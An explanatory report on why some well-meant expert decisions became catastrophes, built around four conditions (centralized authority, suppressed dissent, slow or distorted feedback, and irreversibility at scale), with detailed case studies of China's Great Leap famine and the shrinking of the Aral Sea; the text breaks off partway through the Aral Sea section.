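# Why Some Sincere Expert Errors Became Catastrophes

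## What a sincere expert error is, and what makes one catastrophic

A sincere expert error is a decision by qualified people who believed it would do good but were mistaken about its effects. Engineers, doctors, economists and ministers make such errors all the time, and most do little harm because somebody notices and the practice stops. A few have killed or sickened thousands or millions of people. Social scientists have studied the serious ones since the 1970s under names such as planning disasters, man-made disasters, policy fiascoes and blunders. Jennings and Lodge (2015), in *Comparing Blunders in Government*, found no agreed definition in this literature, only a shared sense of large-scale, foreseeable mistakes. The definition above is narrower in requiring competence and good faith, but broader in not requiring that anyone could have foreseen the harm. People usually judge foreseeability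 after the harm, when they know what to look for.

Protzen and Harris report that the design theorist Horst Rittel distinguished two ways planners can be wrong about effects. A plan can miss its aim, or it can achieve its aim but cause damage as a side effect. Protzen and Harris's example of the second is the insecticide DDT, which nearly wiped out malaria but did considerable harm to the environment. This second kind of error is probably harder to catch, because the figures that planners collect look good.

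### Fraud, accepted harm and bad luck

A company that hides deaths in its drug trials commits fraud, because its managers know that the claim of safety is false. A ministry that floods a valley for a reservoir, expecting the villagers to lose their homes and judging the electricity worth it, may be acting wrongly, but it is not mistaken about the effects. Both cases are easy to distinguish from sincere error in principle but harder to distinguish in the archives, since official aims can conceal other motives, as Jennings and Lodge point out, and the people involved tend to rationalize their own part afterward.

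Distinguishing expert error from bad luck takes longer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in a system with millions of interacting parts, trivial faults will occasionally coincide in a way nobody could have predicted. He called the result a normal accident. His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where four unremarkable faults coincided: a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a stuck relief valve. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes another kind of accident, the epistemic accident, in which engineers have good grounds for a belief that is false. Downer's case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988; a flight attendant died. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps, so that a tear would flap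 open around one panel and let the pressure out safely. They had allowed for cracks of forty inches, but the skin was weakened by corrosion and metal fatigue and did not tear as they had expected.

Downer concludes that a normal accident is unlikely to happen again, because the coincidence behind it was so improbable, but that an epistemic accident is likely to recur, because other aircraft built on the same assumption share the same weakness. Sincere expert errors resemble Flight 243 in this respect, because they keep doing harm for as long as the practice based on them continues. The amount of harm therefore depends greatly on how soon the practice ends.

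Losing a known gamble is also bad luck. A surgeon who says that one operation in fifty goes wrong has not made an error when one does. Roy and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Grappling with Ignorance*, describe situations in which decision makers cannot list the possible outcomes, and they distinguish people who recognize this from people who do not. Unrecognized ignorance belongs with sincere error, because a planner who never thought of a side effect acted, for practical purposes, on the belief that there was none.

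Good faith at the start of a project also doesn't guarantee good faith three years later. *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (2010), an article in *California Management Review*, describes a software project that the FBI began in 2001 and meant to finish within three years. Requirements grew and costs rose. The bureau removed an internal whistleblower who had tried to draw attention to the trouble, and in 2004 it hired a consultant to review the work. In March, before the review was finished, the FBI's director told a House subcommittee that the bureau had corrected the problems and that he expected the last piece by summer. The consultant's report of January 2005 showed otherwise. This could have happened without anyone lying. The director may well have believed what he told Congress, and the bureau had already removed the whistleblower, who could have told him otherwise.

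Toft (1992), in *The Failure of Hindsight*, observed that people have often known the cause of a man-made disaster beforehand and done little or nothing about it. Sincerity therefore has to be judged at a particular time. A decision counts as a sincere expert error if the people who made it believed in it when they made it. If they carry on after a credible warning reaches them, each further month looks more like knowingly accepted harm. Many people fall between the two because they took care not to find out.

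### Four conditions

If experts err in good faith all the time, something other than the error must explain why a few errors become catastrophes. Four conditions are the most likely explanations.

- Centralized authority means that one body can impose a decision on everyone affected, with no one else able to refuse or try something different. A landlord who controls the only thermostat in a building can overheat every apartment at once.
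- Suppressed dissent means that an organization punishes, ignores or filters out the people who see the error before their objection reaches those who decide. A kitchen hand who thinks the fish smells wrong keeps quiet because the chef fired the last person who complained.
- Feedback can be slow, so that the harm becomes visible only long after the decision that caused it, or distorted, so that reports arrive on time but give a false picture. A homeowner who plants a tree too near the house learns of the mistake twenty years later, when the roots reach the drains; a driver with a fuel gauge stuck at half full gets an instant reading and runs dry anyway.
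- Irreversibility means that no one can undo the harm, or the practice that causes it, at an acceptable cost once the error is known, and it matters most in combination with scale, the number of people exposed to the same decision before its effects are known. A cook who oversalts one bowl can throw it away, but one who oversalts the only pot of soup for two hundred guests has nothing else to serve.

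### Where the list comes from

The list draws on four authors, though none of them gives it in this form. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott asked why so many well-meant schemes of social engineering, such as Soviet collectivization and forced resettlement in Tanzania, had ended in tragedy. He traced the worst of them to four elements. One is state simplification, in which officials replace a tangled local reality with a standard grid that they can record and manipulate from the center. His model is the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which counted the timber a forest yielded but not the fodder, medicines and grazing that villagers took from it. The other three are high-modernist ideology, an uncritical faith that scientific planning can redesign society; an authoritarian state willing to use its full coercive power to carry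 out the design; and a civil society too weak to resist.

Scott holds that a full-fledged disaster needs all four, a claim that critics dispute. (His third chapter, *Authoritarian High Modernism*, has only three, because there he treats the ideology as the ambition to order society and not as a separate element.) Simplification corresponds to distorted feedback in the list above, since officials who consult only the grid get reports on the wrong things. The authoritarian state corresponds to centralized authority, and the weak civil society corresponds, at least in part, to suppressed dissent. High modernism matches none of the conditions because it is closer to the error itself, the confident belief that the plan will work. Scott notes that political interests were also involved, since huge dams and grid cities served those of the officials who favored them. He did not think the vision was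 dangerous on its own, and he writes that it could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organized citizens.

Planning can go badly wrong without an authoritarian state. In *Great Planning Disasters*, the planning scholar Peter Hall (1982) took his cases from democracies: London's third airport and its motorways, the Concorde airliner, San Francisco's BART railway and the Sydney Opera House. These were failures of money and judgment more than of human life, and not all the verdicts have lasted. *Great Planning Disasters* acknowledges, as Jennings and Lodge note, that the Opera House turned out to be a triumph, and *Policy Disasters*, an article on Britain's record, remarks that people rarely agree on what counts as a disaster, even with hindsight. Hall's cases show that a single very large project can make an error large and irreversible without coercion. He also included two near-disasters,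 California's new campuses and Britain's national library, which raise the question of how some projects escape disaster.

The conditions of dissent and feedback come mostly from Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied the public inquiries that follow accidents and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. His central idea was the incubation period, when events that contradict accepted beliefs build up unnoticed, often for years, until some trigger exposes them. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, lists his reasons why nobody notices, including rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, "decoy" problems that distract from bigger ones, and a reluctance to fear the worst. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, similarly describes how an organization filters out warning signals or fails to recognize them, so problems build up until the whole organization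 fails. Turner also thought that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster without time and the resources of a large organization. He wrote that the hierarchy can amplify an error made near the organizing center.

The idea of irreversibility owes most to David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology from the late 1970s. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his account of that dilemma from his 1980 book. People can control a technology in its early stages, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. One of his examples was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the later difficulty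 to constituencies that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue. Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, among others. In his terms, a technology tolerates error when people can discover and remedy a mistaken decision quickly and the mistake makes little difference to the final result.

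### An accounting rule

Turner's remark about resources and time and Collingridge's about the speed of remedy together suggest a calculation. The version below is this report's own.

Total harm = people exposed × harm per person per month × months of correction time + whatever remains after correction

Correction time is the time from the start of a harmful practice to its end. It consists of the time to notice the harm, the time to convince the decision-maker and the time to act.

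Take an invented product that harms 1 in 10,000 of its users each month and leaves nothing behind once they stop.

| People exposed | New victims each month | Correction time | Total victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 3 months | 300 |
| 1 million | 100 | 36 months | 3,600 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 36 months | 36,000 |

The product and its approvers' mistake are the same in every row. Suppose the product also leaves a latent illness in 1 of every 1,000 people who have ever used it. With a million users, that adds 1,000 victims, whether the correction comes after 3 months or after 36. Only limiting the number of users until the effects were known would have reduced this part of the harm, which is why irreversibility and scale count as one condition.

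The other conditions affect different terms. Centralized authority increases the number of people exposed, because one decision reaches everyone. It also lengthens the time to notice, because no neighboring town or hospital has done things differently and can serve as a comparison. It can shorten the time to act, though, since a central authority may need only a single order once it is convinced. Slow feedback lengthens the time to notice. Distorted feedback does too, and it also lengthens the time to convince, because the decision-maker has reassuring figures to set against the complaint. Suppressed dissent mainly lengthens the time to convince, which has no upper limit if the objection never reaches the decision-maker. Irreversibility lengthens the time to act and adds to what remains afterwards. None of the four conditions has much effect on harm per person per month, which depends mostly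 on the drug or the dam itself.

The rule is crude because it assumes a steady rate of harm, which real cases seldom have, and leaves out any good the practice was doing. It is therefore not enough to determine when the practice should stop.

An institutional check is a person or body with the power and duty to stop, delay or reverse other people's decisions. This includes a drug regulator with a veto but not an adviser who can only write memos. A check can limit the number of people exposed by holding a practice back, or shorten the correction time by ending one. How readily it does either depends on the burden of proof, which is the rule that decides whether those who want to proceed or those who want to stop must produce evidence. In the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, neither side has much evidence, so the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

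Several checks may also be no more useful than one if the judges make correlated errors, which are mistakes they have in common because they share data, training or incentives. Genus and Stirling call one example the "Kehoe" problem, after the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. Officials who consulted the science independently could all have repeated his mistake.

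The six cases differ in political system, in which of the conditions were present and in how the error ended. China's Great Leap famine and the drying of the Aral Sea happened under one-party states, although the Soviet leadership cancelled a related plan to divert Siberian rivers. In Bangladesh, a campaign for clean drinking water relied on wells that turned out to contain arsenic. Thalidomide, a sedative that damaged unborn children, did very different amounts of harm in the four countries compared. The United States halted its 1976 swine flu vaccination program within months, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, within days. Four of the six cases include an error that somebody averted or stopped early, because catastrophes alone could not show why other errors did less harm.

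## China's Great Leap famine, 1958 to 1962

The Great Leap famine killed more people than the other five cases combined, and all four conditions were present. It grew out of the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, launched in 1958 to industrialize a poor farming country within a few years. He aimed to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*. The planners expected harvests to rise so fast that the villages could feed growing cities, pay for imported machinery and still spare workers to make steel, but harvests fell and the state took more grain than before.

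No reliable count of the dead exists. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 million by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by the demographer Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. These are estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected at an ordinary death rate, so they depend on which years the researcher treats as ordinary and how many deaths the local registers missed. Kasahara and Li (2019), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put lost or postponed births at 30 to 33 million.

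Death rates varied widely from place to place. Official figures put the national rate at 12 per thousand in 1958 and 25 per thousand in 1960. Over those two years, the rate rose from 9 to 18 in Jiangsu province and from 12 to 69 in neighboring Anhui. In the worst counties, one person in five died in 1960. Jiangsu and Anhui answered to the same central authority, so that authority alone can't explain why the rate rose so much more in Anhui.

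### What the planners believed and ordered

The Party began to collectivize farming in 1952, at first in cooperatives of 20 to 200 households that peasants could leave. Government planners, like their Soviet counterparts, believed that very large farms would be more productive. In 1958 the Party merged the cooperatives into about 24,000 communes averaging 5,000 households each, and made membership compulsory. The communes stored the harvest and served free meals in mess halls. The government banned private stores of grain, closed the food markets and stopped peasants from moving away, so families who disagreed with the planners could not opt out.

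The planners also had a theory about yields. Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who dominated Soviet biology under Stalin, rejected genetics and taught that plants of the same species do not compete with one another. If that were true, farmers could sow seed several times as thickly and harvest several times as much. Chinese institutes had taught Lysenko's doctrine as official science in the early 1950s, and close planting was one of the eight points in Mao's 1958 farming charter. Deep plowing, which also came from Soviet agronomy, was supposed to let roots grow deeper in loosened soil and support bigger plants.

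Close planting and deep plowing both have sensible moderate forms, since farmers can plant too thinly and compacted soil does need breaking up. But crowded seedlings shade and starve each other, and plowing or digging a meter deep buries the fertile topsoil and wastes a great deal of labor. A farmer with his own land could have tried either method on one corner of a field, but commune members planted as county officials told them to. The grain lost to the two practices is hard to estimate because millions of workers left the fields for furnaces and construction sites at the same time.

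Kasahara and Li attribute a large part of the fall in output to communes sowing less land with grain. Communes sowed less partly because the leadership believed it had too much grain. When Mao visited Xushui county in August 1958, he asked local officials what they would do with their surplus, and that winter the Party told communes to plant less land more intensively.

Each autumn the state collected grain by quota, aiming to take everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed. The central government set a quota for each province, and provinces divided theirs among prefectures, which did the same among counties. Total procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, though the 1959 harvest fell by 15%. Grain exports more than doubled between 1957 and 1959, from 1.9 to 4.1 million tons, to repay Soviet loans and buy industrial equipment.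 The planners also ordered the extermination of sparrows, which eat grain, and expected still larger harvests as a result.

### How the harvest reports grew

In the summer of 1958 local officials began to announce record yields, which they called satellites after the Soviet Sputnik. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) collects 1,888 of these figures, covering 865 counties, from the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Some officials had peasants dig up ripening plants from several fields and pack them into one before the inspectors arrived. Clerks at each level added up the figures from the level below. By the time the totals reached Beijing, they overstated the national harvest by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959.

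Officials at every level had a reason to inflate harvest figures. A commune leader who reported an ordinary yield looked lazy or disloyal if his neighbor had claimed triple the usual amount. County and provincial secretaries wanted totals that compared well with those of other counties and provinces. According to He and Wu, Mao praised the record harvest claims because he needed them to silence colleagues who thought the plan was rash. Newspapers could not print contrary figures, so China lacked the free press that the economist Amartya Sen considered a decisive safeguard against famine.

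Telling the truth had also become dangerous. In early 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom", and he got much more than he expected. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began that June, the Party branded nearly half a million people as rightists, took away their jobs and sent many to labor camps. Objecting to the grain quotas was one of the main grounds for being branded a rightist. The campaign also removed statisticians and demographers who would otherwise have been estimating the 1959 harvest.

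He and Wu tested whether this purge made the famine worse. They counted the purge's victims in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 per county, and compared how counties with heavy and light purges changed once the Leap began. They classed grain collection as excessive if it left less than 165 kilograms per person, the state's minimum yearly ration for a city adult doing little physical work. Officials in a county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile) were 11 percentage points more likely to take too much grain than officials in a county with 55 (the 25th percentile). The predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand in the first county and 26 in the second. He and Wu found no such pattern for two earlier campaigns of repression that were unconnected with grain policy.

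Two deaths per thousand is a small difference in a famine of this size, but a comparison of counties measures only the effect of purging some counties more heavily than others. If the campaign frightened officials everywhere, as it probably did, the estimate leaves out most of its effect.

Officials who had falsely reported enormous surpluses then had to deliver grain based on those figures, because Beijing required them to hand over 80 to 90% of any surplus. When the granaries held less than reported, officials accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their houses, detained heads of households and withheld rations.

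The accusation of under-reporting was false in most villages by then, but it had some basis. Meng and colleagues point out that local leaders had under-reported harvests for years to protect their villagers, keep some grain for themselves or hold down the next year's quota. Beijing had run campaigns against the practice. An official who truthfully reported a shortage in 1959 therefore sounded just like one who was hiding grain, and the top leaders had no quick way to tell them apart.

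Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, conclude that inflated yield reports kept the central government from recognizing how widespread the famine was, or organizing systematic relief, until two years after it began. Kasahara and Li provide some indirect evidence for this. They find fewer deaths associated with grain exports in counties close to a railway and in counties with many Party members. They suggest that provincial governments could check claims of shortage there and reduce their demands for grain accordingly.

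In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011), James Kung and Shuo Chen looked for an explanation in officials' career incentives. They compared provinces run by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had fewer privileges and therefore more to gain from promotion. The alternates took proportionally more grain, and Kung and Chen attributed about 16% of famine deaths to such radicalism. The finding is now in serious doubt. In a 2023 notice with the same title, the editors of the *American Political Science Review* warned that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung had already retested the idea in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) on officials ranked near the line between full and alternate membership, and he still found a difference in procurement. Results from He and Wu make it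 more plausible that officials over-performed under political pressure, but they concern fear rather than ambition.

### Lushan

Mao himself began to pull back in the spring of 1959. In a letter that April, he told officials down to the village team to promise only the yields they could achieve, and he warned against planting too densely. When the leadership met in July at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, many expected the retreat to continue.

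Peng Dehuai, the defense minister, had seen conditions in the countryside. During the meeting he wrote Mao a private letter criticizing the exaggerated reports and the waste. Meng and colleagues know of no other high-level leader who voiced concern about a possible famine. Mao circulated the letter, then denounced it as an attack on the Party's line. In August the Central Committee condemned Peng and a few colleagues as an anti-Party clique, and in September Lin Biao replaced him as defense minister. A campaign against "right opportunists" then spread through the provinces and counties.

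The state collected its grain in October and November, and the 1959 harvest was far below plan. County secretaries who had to choose between reporting a shortfall and squeezing the villages had just watched one of China's most famous soldiers lose his post for raising the subject. The Party brought back Leap policies it had been relaxing, and the state took a share of the harvest about 28% higher than the year before.

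Meng and colleagues think that if the other leaders had believed Peng in July, they could have lowered procurement that autumn and reduced the number of deaths. The leaders argued that reports of falling harvests were untrue, or that any shortage came from lax enforcement of the collective system. About seven men on the Standing Committee, the Party's top body, made nearly every decision about procurement, and Mao had cut its meetings from two a week to six a year. No other body could therefore act on an objection that failed at Lushan. Nobody has measured how many deaths the purge added, and comparing regions could not show it, because news of the purge reached all of them at the same time.

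### Enough food on average

Meng and colleagues accept that the harvest fell and that the state took too much of what remained, which is the usual explanation of the famine, but they deny that this was enough to cause mass death. Their main sample covers 19 of China's 24 provinces, with 77% of the population and about 87% of the famine deaths. They first subtracted procurement from production and divided the rest by the rural population. The 1959 harvest, which had to feed people through the terrible year of 1960, left villagers an average of 2,329 calories a day. Meng and colleagues put the average requirement at 1,871 calories for heavy labor and healthy child growth, and at 804 for staying alive. Average rural food was therefore almost three times the level that would have prevented mass death.

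If the average food supply was sufficient, some villages must have had far less than others. Meng and colleagues found that more people died during the famine in provinces that had produced more grain, although one might expect the poorest farming regions to have starved. They related the number of deaths in each province to its grain output in the previous year, holding population constant. In ordinary years, output per head made no measurable difference to mortality.

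The researchers did not rely on reported harvests, because false statistics could have created this pattern. They estimated each province's output from its temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship that held in years outside the Leap. These inputs accounted for 93% of the variation in output. They also looked at 511 counties in the 1990 census, where a severe famine appears as a shortage of people born during it or shortly before. The shortage was larger in counties with better growing conditions. Political zeal does not explain the pattern either, because productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the Leap less zealously.

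They explain this by how the state set quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota at the start of the year based on past harvests, and because checking a harvest often took more than twelve months, the figures were usually at least two years old. The quota did not change when the crop failed. The state also took a larger share of the harvest from more productive regions.

An example with invented numbers shows why this combination is dangerous. Suppose the state sets every quota so that an expected harvest would leave 200 kilograms per person. People need 110 kilograms to survive, and the harvest is 20% below expectations everywhere.

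| Kilograms per head | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 300 |
| Quota | 300 | 100 |
| Actual harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Left to eat | 100 | 140 |
| Needed to survive | 110 | 110 |

Region A, with the better land, starves, while Region B gets by. If their populations are equal, the average left to eat is 120 kilograms, which would have kept everyone alive. The planners meant to leave 200 kilograms in each region, but the whole shortfall comes out of the villagers' share, and the shortfall is larger where the harvest is larger:

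Left to eat = 200 − 20% of the expected harvest

Under this rule, any region that expected more than 450 kilograms a head goes hungry. The state could have prevented that by taking 280 kilograms a head from A and 120 from B. It would have collected the same total and left 120 kilograms a head in each region, but it would have had to know the actual harvests in time.

False reports make the outcome in this example much worse. If both regions exaggerate by 10%, the state expects 550 and 330 kilograms, which leaves Region A with 50 kilograms and Region B with 110. The average falls to 80, and no redistribution between the two regions can save everyone. Meng and colleagues regard exaggeration and inflexibility as complementary because exaggeration raises the target and inflexibility prevents anyone from lowering it after the harvest.

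The government kept quotas inflexible partly because local leaders both overstated and understated their harvests, and adjusting quotas to their latest reports would have encouraged more lying. Fixed quotas made lying less rewarding, but they also made planners slower to respond to real changes in the harvest. This delay did little harm until a bad year.

To estimate how many deaths the procurement rule caused, Meng and colleagues calculated a production gap for each province and year, which is the harvest officials would have expected minus the actual harvest. Death rates were roughly flat where the gap was zero or negative, and rose with the gap where it was positive. With no gap, the model predicts 10.3 deaths per thousand people, close to the rate of 10.7 in the years just before the famine. In what they call a crude calculation, they estimate that the rule accounts for 32 to 43% of famine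 deaths, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

He and Wu's county records show a lower average, with less than 165 kilograms of grain left per head in the famine years. At Meng and colleagues' conversion rate, 165 kilograms a year is about 1,620 calories a day, which is twice their survival level but too little for heavy farm work. Their own estimate of 2,329 calories corresponds to about 237 kilograms, so He and Wu's figure for what remained in the villages is lower by around 30% or more. If He and Wu are closer to the truth, general shortage mattered more, and unequal distribution somewhat less, than Meng and colleagues believe.

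Kasahara and Li also criticize the main regressions of Meng and colleagues for not allowing for lasting differences among provinces. Kasahara and Li use county data to estimate how many of China's excess deaths in 1960 would not have occurred if one factor had stayed as it was in 1957.

| Factor held at its 1957 level | Fewer excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest taken | 61% |
| Farm output | 45% |
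| Rules for setting quotas | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages overlap and do not add up to 100, because lower procurement would have made less difference if the harvest had been good. They still make the government's explanation, bad weather, look weak. The 27% is not quite comparable to the 32 to 43%, because it covers only the tightening of the rules since 1957. Both studies support the view that a more flexible system would have saved millions of people, but not that it would have saved everyone.

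### The sparrow campaign

The Party's plan for agriculture in the mid-1950s listed four pests to eliminate: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were included because farmers had complained to Mao that the birds ate grain. Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objected. He pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, then suffered plagues of insects and had to import more sparrows. American and Australian cities had brought sparrows in to control pests. Zhu asked for more research before anyone decided whether the birds did more harm than good. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but insects can make up 70 to 80% of the diet of their young.

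Mao went ahead and pressed the campaign at several meetings in the spring of 1958. People tore down nests, smashed eggs and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, cite an estimate that about two billion sparrows died in two years. They also relate that some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, whose staff would not let the hunters in. A crowd with drums surrounded the building, and after two days the Poles were shoveling away dead birds.

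Nobody had counted sparrows county by county before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues had to estimate where they had lived. They used modern birdwatchers' sightings to work out which climates, soils and elevations suit sparrows, and scored every county on its suitability. They then compared harvests before and after 1958 in counties with high and low scores. If sparrows had been protecting the crops, harvests should have suffered most in the counties that had the most sparrows to lose. The harvest figures cover 421 rice-growing and 495 wheat-growing counties. Most come from local histories that county committees compiled in the 1990s, when there was no longer any reason to make the Leap look good.

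Between 1958 and 1961, rice output fell by an additional 5.3% and wheat output by an additional 8.7% for each standard deviation increase in the sparrow score. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, showed no such additional decline. Frank and colleagues calculate that the campaign accounts for about a fifth of the crop losses during the famine and for 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5% of the total.

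The estimate of crop losses is better supported than the estimate of deaths. When the full range of scores is used, the overall effect on mortality from 1958 to 1961 is indistinguishable from zero, and a clear increase appears only in 1960. However, a simpler comparison, between counties above and below the middle score, shows higher mortality for the whole period. The figure of nearly two million deaths also assumes that deaths rise in proportion to the score.

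The lost grain need not have killed so many people. In the counties where sparrows had been most common, the state procured more grain while the crop was shrinking, and procurement did not fall until 1961. Frank and colleagues infer from this that the central government expected the campaign to increase harvests and demanded its share of the gain in advance. As late as 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin claimed that yields were growing steadily now that most of the sparrows were gone. The inference is reasonable, but counties that could boast of killing many sparrows may also have boasted of large harvests, which would have raised their quotas as well.

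The campaign ended much as a mistaken policy should, after Mao received evidence against it. By 1959 insects had stripped trees bare in several cities, and scientists protested again. In November Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report with detailed figures on what sparrows eat. Mao read it and had it passed to the Academy's scientists, who held two conferences on it. In March 1960 he decided to stop the killing, and in April bedbugs formally replaced sparrows on the list of pests. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues had trouble confirming the purchase. Rice and wheat output had returned to its earlier level by about 1965.

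Zhang wrote his report only three months after the Central Committee condemned Peng Dehuai, which shows that it was still possible to tell Mao he was wrong, at least about sparrows. Zhang held a Party post, he could point to bare trees as well as figures, and admitting the mistake about sparrows did not call the communes or the quotas into question. Any of these may have helped him succeed where Zhu Xi had failed.

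Mao's government was slower to correct its grain policy. Villagers knew about the hunger as soon as the mess halls ran out of food, but the government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. It then sent workers back to the farms, cut city rations and let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on their own plots. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, drew down thirty million tons of reserves and began importing grain instead of exporting it. Mortality returned to its earlier trend in 1962. Most of the delay was spent convincing the leadership, which had grain in store and could have stopped the exports itself.

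### Did the leaders believe in it?

There is good evidence that Party leaders sincerely expected enough grain in 1958, since a government that foresaw a shortage would hardly have told its farmers to sow less. Meng and colleagues allow that the leaders may have been genuinely over-optimistic about harvests even in 1959, and Kung describes the Leap as a case in which a dictator's well-intended policies had disastrous results. The word "expert" fits less well, because Mao was not an agronomist and he overruled biologists on the campaign to kill sparrows.

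Mao also knew the danger, having himself warned Party members in 1957 not to repeat what he called Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain from the peasants. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, argues from Chinese state archives that the Leap failed from the outset to raise farm output, and that this was quickly evident and deliberately ignored.

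Dikötter goes further in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, where he maintains that Mao received many reports from the countryside, knew about the horror and still pushed for more grain. His best-known evidence is the minutes of a secret meeting in Shanghai on March 25, 1959. At that meeting, he says, Mao ordered the Party to procure up to a third of all available grain and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill.

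Critics of this reading, including the historian Anthony Garnaut, reply that Mao was talking about industry. The meeting was discussing how many large construction projects to cancel so that the others could get enough materials, and these critics take the half that had to die as a metaphor for the canceled projects. If they are right, the remark is not evidence of what Mao was prepared to do to villagers. Dikötter would still have the rest of his case, which concerns the reports that reached Mao. Those reports are harder to interpret than they look, because Mao also received thousands of others describing record harvests and had some reason to think that villages hid grain.

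Dating the decisions removes much of the disagreement. The communes, the planting methods and the sparrow campaign of 1958 were sincere errors. By the autumn of 1959, Peng had lost his post for giving a warning, and Mao's April letter shows that he knew officials were promising impossible yields. The leadership still took more grain without finding out whether the villages could spare it. The famine's worst months, in early 1960, came after that decision.

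## The Aral Sea, and the Siberian river diversion that was cancelled

Soviet water planners, unlike Mao's grain planners, largely got the result they had forecast. From the 1950s they took more and more water from two Central Asian rivers to irrigate the desert, mainly for cotton. They knew this would shrink the Aral Sea, which the rivers feed. It did, but the damage around its shores was far worse than most of them had thought possible. In the 1970s and early 1980s the same water ministry designed a canal to bring Siberian water south, but the Communist Party stopped the project in 1986, before any water had flowed.

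### A lake with no outlet

The Aral Sea lies in the desert between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. No river flows out of it, so its level depends on whether the Amu Darya, the Syr Darya and a little rain replace the water that evaporates. *Desiccation of the Aral Sea* (1988), by the American geographer Philip Micklin, gives the yearly averages, rounded here to whole cubic kilometers.

| Period | River inflow | Rain and snow | Evaporation | Change in volume |
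|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–60 | 55 | 8 | 64 | −1 |
| 1960–70 | 43 | 8 | 63 | −12 |
| 1970–85 | 16 | 7 | 56 | −33 |

A smaller lake evaporates less, so the shrinking eventually stops. Before 1960 the Aral lost a layer of water about 0.85 meters deep each year, after allowing for rain. Its stable size then follows from a division:

Stable area = yearly inflow ÷ 0.85 meters

An inflow of 55 cubic kilometers a year supports a lake of about 65,000 square kilometers, roughly the Aral's former area. An inflow of 10 cubic kilometers supports about 12,000 square kilometers, the same area Micklin projected for a southern remnant fed only by drainage and groundwater. The salt stays behind as the lake shrinks, so the smaller lake is also much saltier. The lake takes decades to reach its new size, so when the level began to drop in the 1960s, most of the shrinkage that the planners had set in motion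 was still to come.

Farmers in the basin had irrigated for some three thousand years without draining the sea. By 1960 they were watering 5 million hectares, up from 3 million in 1900, and the inflow to the sea had not measurably changed. Only about half the water that left the mountains had reached the Aral, because the rest evaporated or soaked away crossing the desert and deltas. Irrigation reduced the spring floods, so the deltas lost less water to reeds and standing pools, and some of the water on the fields drained back into the rivers. These savings roughly offset what the crops used.

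By the 1960s little more water could be saved in this way, and further irrigation took water that would have reached the sea. The new schemes also needed more water than the old ones. Dry steppe soils absorbed huge volumes, water evaporated from the reservoirs, and many new fields drained into desert hollows instead of the rivers. The Karakum Canal, which runs 1,300 kilometers west from the Amu Darya, took 225 cubic kilometers between 1956 and 1986, none of which reached the Aral. This was equal to a fifth of the sea's volume in 1960. By 1980 irrigation in the basin used up 80 cubic kilometers a year, out of an average of 111 that flowed from the mountains.

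### What the planners expected

Planners in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that expanding irrigation would make the sea much smaller. A number of experts thought this was worthwhile because a cubic meter of river water brought in far more money when used for irrigation than when it reached the Aral. Some thought it desirable and inevitable that the sea would shrink to a small pool of brine. They compared the income from irrigated farming with the sea's tangible economic benefits, such as fish, and left out any benefit that had no price.

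They also had reasons for expecting few side effects. Some scientists argued that the sea had little effect on the climate beyond its immediate shore. They also thought salt was a minor danger, because the retreating water would first deposit calcium carbonate and calcium sulfate, which blow around easily but do plants little harm. The more poisonous sodium salts would be deposited later, and a hard crust of sodium chloride would hold them in place. Some optimists even expected to farm the seabed. A few scientists warned of serious damage, but the planners ignored them.

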